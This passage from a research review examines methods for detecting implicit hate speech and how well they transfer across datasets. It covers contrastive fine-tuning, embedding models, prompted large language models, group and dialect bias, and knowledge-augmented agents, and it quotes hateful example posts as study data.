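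The labelled posts also have to resemble the posts the model will classify. In HatEval, tweets containing certain hashtags and terms are labelled "hate" at different rates in the official training and test sets. Models trained on 2,000 human labels from the training set, along with labels from LLaMA-3, scored about 0.87 on other tweets from that set but only 0.66 to 0.68 on the official test set. This mismatch probably also explains why the models that Bourgeade and colleagues trained on HatEval did so badly on its own test set.

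When a model lacks the knowledge to interpret a comment, it needs other material that provides that knowledge. In Ecuador, unlabelled local tweets and new vocabulary improved the detection of covert racism. Comments from Melbourne might teach a model what "licorice stick" means there, but they would help less with "Tall & skinny again?". To classify that comment reliably, the model would also need the news story above it.

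## Which training methods improve transfer?

Several training methods reduce the drop in performance on new datasets, but none eliminates it. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, BERT fine-tuned on the Implicit Hate Corpus scores 27 macro F1 points lower than BERT trained on the target corpus. Methods that change only the fine-tuning recover at most about eight of those points. Training on messages that people wrote to fool a classifier helps about as much, and a newer kind of encoder, built from a large language model, appears to help more.

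### Pulling related posts together

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, depends only on how well the model predicts each post's label. A model can reduce it with any feature that separates the classes in the training data, even one that doesn't separate them in other data. Contrastive learning also trains the model to place the vectors of related texts close together and those of unrelated texts far apart.

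In supervised contrastive learning, posts are related if they have the same label. The loss for post i is:

L_i = −(1 / |P|) × Σ_{p in P} log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_{a ≠ i} exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

Here z_i is the vector for post i, scaled to length 1, so z_i · z_p measures the similarity of posts i and p on a scale from −1 to 1. P contains the other posts in the batch with the same label as post i, and the sum in the denominator covers all other posts in the batch. The temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

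Kim, Park and Han (2022), in *Generalizable Implicit Hate Speech Detection using Contrastive Learning*, quote three tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus that can serve as a tiny batch:

- Post A (hate): "my world orbits around whites as it should"
- Post B (hate): "send them back to the countries they came from"
- Post C (not hate): a complaint that "white supremacy logic" treats native people as less than human

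Suppose the encoder at first places A closer to C than to B, because A and C both mention white people. With τ = 0.5 and invented similarities, training could change the loss for A as follows:

| | Similarity of A and B | Similarity of A and C | Fraction inside the logarithm | Loss for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.49 / (1.49 + 3.32) = 0.31 | 1.17 |
| After | 0.7 | 0.1 | 4.06 / (4.06 + 1.22) = 0.77 | 0.26 |

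A lower temperature punishes the first arrangement more. With τ = 0.1, its loss would be 4.02.

The model still has to learn the labels, so training minimises a weighted sum of both losses:

L = λ × cross-entropy loss + (1 − λ) × contrastive loss

Posts A and B share little apart from their label. One puts white people at the centre of the world and the other demands deportation, so pulling their representations together may not teach the model much about either. Three studies used this loss when training BERT on the Implicit Hate Corpus. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus and DynaHate, the effect ranged from a drop of about one point to a gain of about three.

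### What counts as related

ImpCon, Kim, Park and Han's method, uses a narrower definition. It pairs each hateful post with the implied statement that an annotator wrote for it. Post A and the tweet "reverse all engines! make america white again" both have the implied statement "People of color are inferior to white people". ImpCon pulls both tweets towards this statement, so they end up near each other despite having few words in common. Harmless posts have no implied statement, so ImpCon pairs each with a copy in which synonyms replace some words.

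The pairing of hateful posts with their implied statements carries over to new posts from the same corpus. On held-out posts, the average similarity between the two was 0.27 after ordinary fine-tuning of BERT and 0.68 with ImpCon.

The benefit on other datasets is smaller. The largest gain that Kim, Park and Han report for BERT is 9.10%, a relative increase in the DynaHate score from 53.1 to 57.9, or 4.8 points. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the improvement from ImpCon came mostly from flagging fewer harmless posts. These false alarms fell from 15.9% to 12.0% of all posts, while missed offensive posts fell only from 28.5% to 27.4% of all posts. About 54% of the posts are offensive, so the detector found 49% of the offensive posts instead of 47%.

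Some of the missed posts attack groups that rarely appear in the training data. One is a joke about an anorexic person, and the word "anorexic" doesn't occur in the training posts. Kim, Park and Han suspect that transfer to unfamiliar groups is limited because each group attracts its own stereotypes.

ImpCon also needs implied statements written by annotators, which only two of the four main datasets include. SharedCon, which Ahn and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not need them. It sorts posts with the same label into clusters by meaning and treats posts in the same cluster as related. It could then match post A with other claims of white superiority and post B with other calls for deportation.

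Almohaimeed and colleagues took a similar approach in 2025 with their closest positive cluster loss. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, by the same group, describes it as moving a post's vector towards the nearest cluster of its class. This also avoids pulling all hateful posts to one place. But if a post starts near the wrong cluster, for instance because of a shared word, the loss would probably move it closer to that cluster.

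Masud and colleagues used BERT's vectors before fine-tuning to measure the average distance between harmless posts, implicit hate and explicit hate in three datasets. Harmless posts were closer to implicit hate than to explicit hate in all three, but only by 0.5% to 3%. Their training method, FiADD, pulls implicit posts towards their implied meaning, pushes the classes apart and gives extra weight to posts near a boundary. It improved detection on the three datasets. They also tried FiADD on sarcasm, irony and stance detection, which tests whether the method suits other tasks but not whether a trained hate detector works on unfamiliar posts.

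### Which posts to push apart

ImpCon treats every text in the batch except a post's own partner as unrelated. If two tweets in a batch both imply that white people are superior, the loss pulls each towards its own copy of the implied statement and pushes the two tweets apart. Most of the other texts in the batch are already so different from the post that pushing them further away does little to improve the model.

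Kim, Jin and colleagues address both problems with LAHN, which pushes a post away only from hard negatives: posts with the opposite label that the model could easily confuse with it. A batch of 16 posts contains few of these, so LAHN keeps a queue of vectors from recent batches, between 512 and 2,048 in their experiments. A second encoder produces the queue's vectors. It is a slow-moving copy of the main one, which keeps older and newer vectors comparable:

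new weights of the copy = 0.999 × its old weights + 0.001 × the main encoder's weights

For each post, LAHN discards the queue entries with the same label and scores the others:

score = similarity to the post × probability that the copy assigns the entry to the post's class

If the post is hateful, a harmless entry with a similarity of 0.8 and a 30% probability of hate scores 0.24. Another with a similarity of 0.6 and a 70% probability scores 0.42, so LAHN ranks it higher even though it is less similar. LAHN keeps only the 16, 32 or 64 entries with the highest scores.

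LAHN doesn't need implied statements. It can encode the same post twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and pair the two slightly different vectors that result. Kim, Jin and colleagues prefer this to replacing words with synonyms, because a changed word can turn a hateful sentence into a harmless one.

LAHN was also tested with parts removed. With RoBERTa on the Implicit Hate Corpus, the queue alone left macro F1 at about 79. Choosing the most similar negatives raised it to 80.0, and adding the probability raised it to 80.6. The test posts came from the same corpus as the training posts, so these results don't show which part helps on a new dataset.

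*Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, from June 2026, uses a gentler rule. Its method, ImpSH, pairs hateful posts with implied statements, as ImpCon does, but pushes each post away from only one negative. ImpSH measures distance as 1 minus similarity and looks in the batch for a post with the opposite label that satisfies:

d_pos < d_neg < d_pos + α

Here d_pos is the distance from the post to its partner, d_neg is the distance to the negative, and α is a margin. ImpSH takes the nearest post in this band and computes:

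L = max(d_pos − d_neg + α, 0)

Suppose d_pos = 0.30, α = 0.20, and the opposite-label posts lie at distances of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.90. ImpSH selects the one at 0.35, for a loss of 0.15. The one at 0.90 is skipped because it is already far enough away, and the one at 0.25 because it is closer than the post's own partner at 0.30.

Skipping the closest negatives could help with the hateful tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus that annotators mislabelled as harmless. Such a tweet resembles other hateful tweets and gets a high probability of hate, so LAHN would rank it near the top of the negatives and train the model to push it away from those tweets. ImpSH avoids some of these cases, although *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* acknowledges that it can still amplify labelling errors. ImpSH also has few posts to choose from because each batch contains only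 eight.

A 2025 method in the comparison by Cheremetiev and colleagues instead uses the model's errors to find hard positives, which are posts with the same label that the model classified differently. BERT trained this way on the Implicit Hate Corpus scored 65.3 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 62.7 on DynaHate.

### Changing the training data

Contrastive learning can also come before fine-tuning. *ConPrompt* (2023), from the group that developed ImpCon, uses ToxiGen for further pretraining. It treats each statement GPT-3 wrote as related to the examples in the prompt that produced it. Each prompt concerns one group and contains either toxic or benign examples, so the pairs give the model indirect information about both the target and the tone.

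Cheremetiev and colleagues report that ConPrompt, fine-tuned on the Implicit Hate Corpus, scored 67.9 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 59.3 on DynaHate. The first score is about 11 points above ordinary BERT in other studies, but its standard deviation between runs is 3.2 points. When trained on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, ConPrompt scores 88.9 on that corpus, about five points above ordinary BERT and higher than the much larger NV-Embed, which suggests that the test data also differ between studies. Testing ConPrompt on ToxiGen would be a poor measure of transfer, because the model has already been trained on it.

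A simpler method is to train on deliberately hard messages, such as those in DynaHate. Kim, Park and Han provide a useful comparison because they fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way on each of three datasets and tested each model on all three.

| Training data | Implicit Hate Corpus | Social Bias Inference Corpus | DynaHate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 77.7 | 56.8 | 53.1 |
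| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 59.6 | 83.8 | 60.3 |
| DynaHate | 66.0 | 66.3 | 78.8 |

Of the three training datasets, DynaHate gives BERT the best results on unfamiliar data. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, BERT trained on DynaHate scores 9.5 points higher than BERT trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus, a larger gain than SharedCon achieves over ordinary fine-tuning. Dataset size can't fully explain DynaHate's advantage, since the Social Bias Inference Corpus is slightly larger but transfers less well to the Implicit Hate Corpus.

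The edited entries in DynaHate may improve transfer, because an entry and the version that an annotator edited to reverse its label serve as hard negatives for each other. But DynaHate also covers its target groups more evenly than the Implicit Hate Corpus, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

### Reusing general datasets

Large datasets of general harmful speech already contain some implicit hate. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* looked for harmful posts that contained none of about 1,800 offensive terms. These made up 14% of the harmful posts in Davidson, 21% in HateXplain, 36% in Founta and 72% in Waseem. However, annotators often overlooked implicit hate or labelled it inconsistently.

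To find the posts that mislead a model, the researchers used 500 trusted examples, half of them harmful, which two experts prepared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune BERT on a general dataset and test it on the trusted examples.
2. For each mistake, find the 10 or 20 most similar training posts that carry the label the model wrongly chose.
3. Remove these posts, train again and repeat.

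The procedure ran for 3 to 16 rounds and removed 6% of the Davidson dataset but 49% of the Waseem dataset. One variant used GPT-4o to relabel the suspect posts, and another also used Llama-3 70B to rewrite explicit ones as implicit hate. Rewriting all 51,000 harmful posts failed because BERT could no longer learn from the result.

The reported gain of 12.9 points comes from one model, trained on Waseem and tested on the implicit-hate dataset THOS_IH. Its score rose from 35.5 to 48.4, but half of the test posts are implicit hate, so random guessing would score about 50. Removing the suspect posts raised the score by an average of 4.4 points across all 12 combinations of training and test data.

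The paper labels these scores F1, but some are too high to be macro F1. Before the clean-up, the Waseem model found 6.4% of the implicit posts in the Implicit Hate Corpus and scored 51.2. With recall that low on a balanced test, macro F1 can't exceed about 40. The scores are consistent with plain accuracy.

Removing the suspect posts raised recall from 6.4% to 64.0%. If the reported scores are accuracies, we can calculate that it also raised the share of other posts that the model flagged from about 4% to 46%, so the additional detections came with many more false alarms.

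### Encoders built from large language models

Cheremetiev and colleagues changed the encoder but kept the training objective. They used four general-purpose embedding models, which turn any text into a vector for tasks such as search. E5 has 560 million parameters and is based on XLM-RoBERTa. Stella, Jasper and NV-Embed are larger and are based on large language models, such as Mistral 7B for NV-Embed.

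Before any training on hate speech datasets, developers had trained these models with contrastive learning on large collections of related texts, often with hard negatives. Cheremetiev and colleagues then put a short instruction before each post, added a two-layer classifier and fine-tuned with ordinary cross-entropy.

The largest reported gains over RoBERTa trained with LAHN are 1.10 points within a dataset and 20.35 points across datasets. The first compares Jasper with LAHN on the Implicit Hate Corpus (81.68 against 80.58). The second compares NV-Embed with LAHN on ToxiGen after both were trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus (84.84 against 64.49). RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning scored 59.35 on ToxiGen in the LAHN study, so the gain over that baseline would be 25.5 points.

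However, Cheremetiev and colleagues copied LAHN's score from its own paper, and the two studies may not have used the same test statements. Cheremetiev and colleagues tested on 940 statements rated by humans. Kim, Jin and colleagues describe the full ToxiGen dataset of 274,186 statements, most of which are labeled only by the prompt that generated them. If they tested on those labels, many of which human readers would dispute, even a perfect detector would have scored below 100%.

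The 20.35-point gain on ToxiGen is the largest partly because few earlier studies tested on that dataset. NV-Embed beats the best earlier score by 9.1 points on the Social Bias Inference Corpus and by 9.5 on DynaHate.

### The scores side by side

The table gives macro F1 for models trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus. Test data match only within a study, so the first row of each study is the baseline for its other rows. In the first two studies, the baseline is an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. Cheremetiev and colleagues didn't test such an encoder across datasets, so the baseline for their study is Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model.

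| Study | Model and method | Social Bias Inference Corpus | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* | BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 56.9 | 53.3 | |
| | BERT, supervised contrastive | 59.8 | 52.2 | |
| | BERT, ImpCon | 60.8 | 57.9 | |
| | BERT, SharedCon | 65.2 | 59.1 | |
| | BERT, ImpSH | 61.4 | 59.2 | |
| Kim, Jin and colleagues | BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 57.1 | 53.7 | 60.8 |
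| | BERT, supervised contrastive | 59.2 | 55.8 | 62.2 |
| | BERT, ImpCon | 54.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| | BERT, LAHN without implied statements | 62.8 | 57.8 | 63.2 |
| Cheremetiev and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| | E5 | | 58.9 | 71.3 |
| | Stella | 72.6 | 63.2 | 80.2 |
| | Jasper | 73.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| | NV-Embed, encoder frozen | 72.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| | NV-Embed | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

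One cell for E5 is empty because the published score is probably a copying error. It is identical to Stella's score and higher than E5's own accuracy.

SharedCon and ImpSH gain four to eight points over ordinary fine-tuning with BERT, and LAHN gains two to six. SharedCon has the best result on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where it closes about 31% of the gap to a model trained on that corpus. On DynaHate, SharedCon and ImpSH are practically tied.

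The ranking depends on the encoder. With HateBERT, ImpSH scores highest on both datasets, with 65.0 and 60.8 against 63.5 and 57.7 for SharedCon. The same ImpSH model scores lowest of all the methods on the Implicit Hate Corpus itself, so choosing a method by its in-dataset score would have ruled out the one that transferred best.

The 2026 study also includes a version of ImpSH that uses synonyms in place of implied statements. With BERT, the implied statements add 2.2 points on the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 4.4 on DynaHate. With HateBERT, they add 6.8 and 6.0. But when the models train on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the benefit with HateBERT almost disappears. Implied statements raise LAHN's average score with RoBERTa but lower it with BERT, so LAHN doesn't clearly need them. Implied statements seem to help mainly when the annotators wrote good ones and the method has no better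 way of choosing its pairs.

Differences of a few points between methods may not mean much. ImpCon with BERT scored 60.7 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus in its own paper and 60.8 in the 2026 study, but only 54.6 when Kim, Jin and colleagues ran it. The test data are probably similar, because the scores for ordinary BERT in these studies differ by less than half a point. How a team sets up a competitor's method can therefore change that method's score by as much as its claimed gain.

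The embedding models' advantage is too large to explain this way. NV-Embed beats Qwen3-8B by 13 to 16 points on the same test posts. It still scores 5 to 9 points higher when its encoder is frozen, so that only the classifier learns from hate speech. Much of what transfers must therefore already be in NV-Embed's general-purpose vectors.

Contrastive training on ordinary text could plausibly explain why NV-Embed transferred better than Qwen3-8B, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect because Cheremetiev and colleagues also fine-tuned the two models differently. They adjusted all of Qwen3-8B's weights but trained only small added matrices in NV-Embed. The heavier fine-tuning might have erased some of Qwen3-8B's general knowledge.

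### Would the gains hold in another country?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the same four English datasets, two of which are largely American or North American. Researchers have tested many methods on them, and methods that did badly were less likely to be published. The version of the Implicit Hate Corpus used in these studies has 5,460 implicit posts, enough to include some of the later additions, so it may share posts with the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

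The remaining errors suggest that racism in other countries would be harder to detect. NV-Embed missed a hateful tweet about the "alt-lite" and the "alt-right", and Cheremetiev and colleagues attribute this error to a lack of background knowledge. If a model with seven billion parameters lacks such knowledge about American politics, it probably has less about the reputation of South Sudanese Australians in Melbourne.

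The probability of hate that NV-Embed assigns to an insult also depends on the target. It gave a sentence calling Jews stupid 69%, the same sentence about Black people 65%, and the same sentence about gay people, who are rarely targets in the Implicit Hate Corpus, 55%. The same insult about a group that never appears in the training data could easily score below the usual threshold of 50%, although Cheremetiev and colleagues didn't test such a group.

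Contrastive learning changes how a model groups its training texts, so it can't teach the model a local meaning that none of those texts contains. For a model trained with ImpCon to learn the Melbourne code, an annotator who knows the code would have to write an implied statement for "Licorice sticks again?", such as "South Sudanese people are criminals". The training data would also need harmless comments about licorice, or the model might flag ordinary mentions of the sweet. SharedCon doesn't need an implied statement, but it might cluster the comment with others about food.

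Some of the other methods would need less local labelling. A small team could write the 500 trusted examples for one country, although the procedure can only clean up what the general dataset already contains. A team could also replace the American examples in ToxiGen's prompts with local ones and repeat ConPrompt's pretraining on the new statements. Further pretraining on local tweets helped in Ecuador, but that study used none of the contrastive methods, so it can't show whether they would help further.

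## Can large language models do without such training data?

Large language models can detect some implicit hate without any labelled posts. In one comparison on the Implicit Hate Corpus, GPT-4.1 came within two points of models fine-tuned on thousands of tweets from the corpus. But prompted models too often flag ordinary tweets as hateful and treat target groups unevenly, and there is little evidence that they recognise coded racism specific to a particular country.

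### Asking for a verdict

To use a large language model as a detector, a researcher writes a prompt that ends where the answer should begin, for example:

> Hate speech attacks people because of a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. The attack may be implied. Swearing and political criticism alone don't count. Answer 1 if this post is hate speech and 0 if it isn't.
>
> Post: "Licorice sticks again?"

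The model computes a probability for each token that could come next. If "0" gets 0.85 and "1" gets 0.10, it will usually answer 0. Its weights don't change, so it can use only the prompt and what it learned in training. For this comment about African Australians in Melbourne, "1" will probably get a low probability unless the model learned the coded language in training.

This is called zero-shot classification because the prompt contains no examples. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, gave GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, a longer zero-shot prompt that lists the protected characteristics and five common forms of hate, including subtle negativity towards a group. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, to 1. At that setting, a model that gives "1" a probability of 0.6 will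 answer "1" about six times in ten, so a borderline post can get different labels on different runs.

In few-shot classification, the prompt also contains some labelled posts. A researcher can add background information or definitions of the labels, or ask the model to explain its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting).

*xList-Hate* replaces the single verdict with ten yes-or-no questions. They include whether the post targets a protected group, whether it blames that group for society's problems, and whether the writer endorses the message or only quotes it. The model answers each question separately. If it refuses or ignores the required format, the software compares the probabilities of the two permitted answers:

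answer = the y in {Yes, No} with the highest log P(y | prompt and the model's text so far)

A small decision tree, trained on labelled posts, then uses the ten answers to classify each post. The method therefore still needs labels, but only to learn how a dataset's annotators weighed the ten factors. Fine-tuned models scored higher on the dataset they were trained on, while the checklist generalised better to other datasets. The five test datasets didn't include any of the four main ones for implicit hate. The checklist also can't make up for knowledge the model lacks. For example, a model that interprets "licorice sticks" as sweets will answer "no" to the question about a protected group.

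### Prompted and fine-tuned models compared

*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) tested both approaches on the Implicit Hate Corpus. One task was to label tweets as harmless, implicit hate or explicit hate, and the other was to sort implicit hate into its six classes. The prompts defined the labels and asked for an explanation before the label. The table shows macro F1.

| Model | Three labels, zero-shot | Three labels, 16-shot | Six classes, zero-shot | Six classes, 16-shot |
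| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-chat (August 2025) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.61 | | 0.64 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.62 | | 0.67 | |

With three labels, GPT-4.1 almost matches the fine-tuned models when its prompt contains no examples and slightly beats them when it does. With six classes, the fine-tuned models lead the best prompted model by 6 to 9 points.

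Adding examples to the prompt helped three of the four models with three labels, but lowered every score with six classes. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, concludes that few-shot prompting can close the gap with fine-tuned models. The six-class results suggest that this doesn't hold for finer distinctions within implicit hate.

A small number of labelled posts was more useful for training than for prompting. Nghiem and colleagues took a Llama model already trained on a general collection of toxic posts and fine-tuned it on what appear to be 256 posts per label. The model also wrote explanations for the correct label and for each wrong one, and was trained to prefer those for the correct label. With three labels and only 7% of the training data, it scored 0.69, higher than every prompted model and the Llama model trained on all the data. Using the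 same number of posts for each label may have helped with the rare explicit class.

Brook and Markov gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from around the start of 2025, only the tweet and the names of the possible labels. It scored a macro F1 of 0.70 at separating hate from non-hate, compared with 0.72 for a small classifier trained on general-purpose sentence vectors. The best fine-tuned systems score about 0.82 on this corpus, though on different versions of it. With six classes, Gemini scored only 0.26. The lack of definitions may partly explain the low score, since GPT-4o-mini, also a small and cheap model, scored 0.42 when given definitions.

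Results on ordinary tweets are much worse. Tonneau and colleagues drew random samples from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022 and had three people label each sampled tweet. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. When about 3 in 1,000 tweets are hateful, a detector that wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones raises about ten false alarms for every hateful tweet.

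Older models that output a score have an advantage, because moderators can review the highest-scoring posts first. When the best such model for each language, usually Google's Perspective, ranked the tweets, half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%. GPT-5.1 returned only a 0 or a 1, so moderators can't use its output to decide which flagged posts to review first.

All these scores come from 2024 and 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. Current models may do better, but newer models don't always score higher on this task. With three labels and no examples, GPT-5-chat scored nine points below the older GPT-4.1.

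### Had the models seen the test posts?

The Implicit Hate Corpus has been public since 2021 and ToxiGen since 2022. Web text from later years may include the posts, their labels, or papers that quote them. A language model trained on that text could output a memorized label without classifying the post.

If a model classified 70% of unfamiliar posts correctly and had memorized the labels for a fifth of the test set, its accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76. That six-point gain is as large as the gap between GPT-5-chat and ModernBERT on the six classes. Memorized labels would also count as correct where the annotators made mistakes. BERT can't have gained from this in pretraining, because Google trained it in 2018, so contamination would make prompted models look better relative to older encoders.

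The scores alone can't show whether this happened. With a score of only 0.51, GPT-5-chat is unlikely to have memorized most of the labels, but it could have memorized some.

Newly written texts are a better check on whether a model has memorized the test data. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a model from August 2025, judge texts that other language models had written about 34 identity groups. Its F1 for hate was 0.865 on an existing public set and 0.846 on a sample of new texts, which it can't have seen in training. The small difference suggests that memory contributed little, although the public set dates from 2025 and may also have appeared too late for GPT-5-mini's training.

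Contamination is also less likely in the test of GPT-5.1 on ordinary tweets, because Tonneau and colleagues published their labels without the tweets' text.

### False alarms and uneven treatment

On the existing public set, GPT-5-mini wrongly labelled 748 harmless texts (about 18%) as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 of 0.864 was practically the same as the best fine-tuned detector's. But Becker and colleagues found large differences between groups. F1 was 0.754 for texts about Asian people and 0.761 for those about Black people, compared with 0.959 for those about Christians. Some of these differences could come from different shares of hateful texts in each group, since F1 depends on that share.

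Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, mostly made the opposite error on ToxiGen, missing hateful statements. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) tested it on 100 statements about each of six groups. Given no examples, it found 75% of the hateful statements about Black people but only 22% of those about Asian people. It wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless statements about Black people, and no more than 2% for any other group. It may have learned to flag statements that mention Black people more readily, which would raise both figures.

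Commercial moderation services have similar problems. *Lost in Moderation* audited five of them between March and August 2024. These services return scores for fixed categories rather than taking a prompt like the one above, and their customers decide what score is high enough to act on. The table shows error rates in percent on the two test sets that contain mostly implicit hate.

| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed | Social Bias Inference Corpus: harmless flagged | Social Bias Inference Corpus: hate missed |
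| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 7.2 | 51.9 | 12.9 | 25.1 |
| Google | 39.1 | 35.5 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 | 63.9 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| OpenAI | 5.6 | 33.2 | 9.0 | 53.4 |
| Perspective | 1.2 | 75.4 | 21.8 | 55.0 |

The 33.2% figure for OpenAI is probably a misprint, because the audit also gives an accuracy of 70.3% on this balanced test set, which implies that the service missed about 54% of the hate.

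Google's service missed the least hate on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, but only because it flagged so much. It marked 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people as toxic, although half were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless statements.

Perspective's results on ToxiGen suggest that its confidence scores are misleadingly low for implicit hate. It ranked hateful statements above harmless ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, but its accuracy was only 62% because most of the hateful statements scored below the threshold. These results don't directly measure calibration, which is whether, for example, 70% of the posts that get a score of 0.7 are hateful.

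A prompted model that answers only 0 or 1 doesn't indicate how confident it is. The probability of the token "1" could serve as a confidence score, but even if the model needs no training data, developers would have to compare that score with some labelled posts from wherever the detector will be used to set a threshold.

### Names and dialect

Researchers also use language models to label text for new datasets, and a model's bias can then pass to detectors trained on those labels. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

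In the first experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about people in short biographies. Versions of each biography differed only in the person's first name. Eighteen of the 19 models rated texts with names associated with Black people as more aggressive than the same texts with names associated with White people. The average gap was 0.012, or about 12 extra "yes" answers per 1,000 texts, and the gap was statistically significant in only one model. The consistent direction suggests a real bias, but the models probably share much of their training text, so they aren't 19 independent pieces of evidence.

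A model's bias on one question doesn't predict its bias on another. All 19 models also rated people with Black-associated names as more employable, which Törnberg suggests may be an overcorrection from later training. An audit that asked only about hiring would have missed the other stereotypes.

Dialect made a much bigger difference than names. The second experiment gave the models the same messages in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Eighteen of the 19 models labeled the AAVE versions toxic more often, with an average gap of 0.091, or about 9 extra "yes" answers per 100. The test used only 20 pairs of messages and measured toxicity, not hate speech. The three Gemini models also did not answer 20% to 25% of the experiment's questions. Still, a detector with this bias would wrongly flag more posts by some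 of the people it is supposed to protect.

### Attempts to supply the missing knowledge

Few researchers have tried to give language models the background knowledge they lack. In *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, Vergani (2026) summarises a review of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025, only six of which combined a large language model with structured sources of knowledge.

Brook and Markov had Gemini 2.0 Flash write background information about each tweet in the Implicit Hate Corpus, without mentioning hate speech in the prompt. They turned the tweet and the background into separate vectors and trained a classifier on the two joined together. This raised macro F1 from 0.72 to 0.75. Using vectors from ConceptNet, an older database of general knowledge, instead raised it to 0.74, so the language model's advantage was small.

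The background also caused new errors. The classifier missed 158 hateful tweets that it had caught without background, and wrongly flagged 187 harmless ones that it had previously passed. One of the missed tweets was "Yes kill all Christians". The background texts were on average more than four times as long as the tweets, and Brook and Markov suspect that the added text can make a short, hateful post look like a description. One of the wrongly flagged tweets warned against joining the "groypers", a far-right group whose name the background had linked to hateful ideologies.

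Gajewska and colleagues tried to represent the targeted communities in moderation decisions. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the moderator, receives a post and the name of the target group, gives a first verdict, and decides whether to consult a second copy, the "community agent". If it does, the system looks up the group on Wikipedia and gives the results to the community agent, which comments on the post. The moderator then makes the final decision. The table shows the percentage of hateful ToxiGen statements that each method detected.

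| Target group | Zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | Community agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black people | 75 | 82 | 80 |
| Asian people | 22 | 54 | 68 |
| Jewish people | 35 | 46 | 75 |
| Muslims | 33 | 56 | 79 |
| Women | 45 | 59 | 71 |
| LGBTQ people | 43 | 59 | 77 |

The agents also reduced the differences between groups, and the system wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless statements on average. However, only 0.29% of ordinary tweets are hateful, so the same error rates would produce about 14 false alarms for every hateful tweet found.

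It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the Wikipedia knowledge. Without advice, the moderator found none of the hateful statements about LGBTQ people, although the same model found 43% with a plain prompt. The moderator's instructions may have made it flag too few statements on its own, which would exaggerate the benefit of consulting an agent. The agents are also not a substitute for members of the community, who often disagree with each other about what is hateful. The system still missed a remark that most cinema cleaners and snack sellers are Asian, which relies on a stereotype about who does low-status work.

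Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, published in August, sort posts by the information needed to understand them:

| Type | Example | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow | "Black people should just go back to the cotton fields." | A small language model classifies it directly |
| Targeted | "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea." | A large model explains the reference, and a trained classifier reads the post with the explanation |
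| Context-dependent | "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that." | Several agents infer the missing context and keep a growing set of notes on how to judge such posts |

The second example may allude to enslaved Africans whom slave traders threw overboard. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four datasets, in less time per post than other methods based on large language models. The approach depends on sorting the posts correctly, which is difficult when a post doesn't seem to be missing anything. "Licorice sticks again?" could pass for a shallow, harmless comment about sweets and never reach the model that might explain it.

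### Racism outside the United States

None of these three projects clearly tests how well models recognise local racism outside the United States. Brook and Markov used tweets from American hate groups and a set of English-language memes about women. Gajewska and colleagues used ToxiGen, whose creators chose its groups from a US perspective. Wang and colleagues used Chinese and English data, but a score on general hate speech in Chinese doesn't show how well a model recognises racism in China. Törnberg also points out that the names and dialect in that study are specific to the United States.

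Gaps in Wikipedia's coverage would probably limit the community agents in other settings. Its long articles on slavery and segregation in the American South help explain a wish to return to "how things were", but it is less likely to explain a joke from the comments on Melbourne news stories.

Prompted models had modest results in earlier tests on local posts, both for GPT-3.5 on Portuguese tweets and for GPT-4 when the prompt named Singapore.

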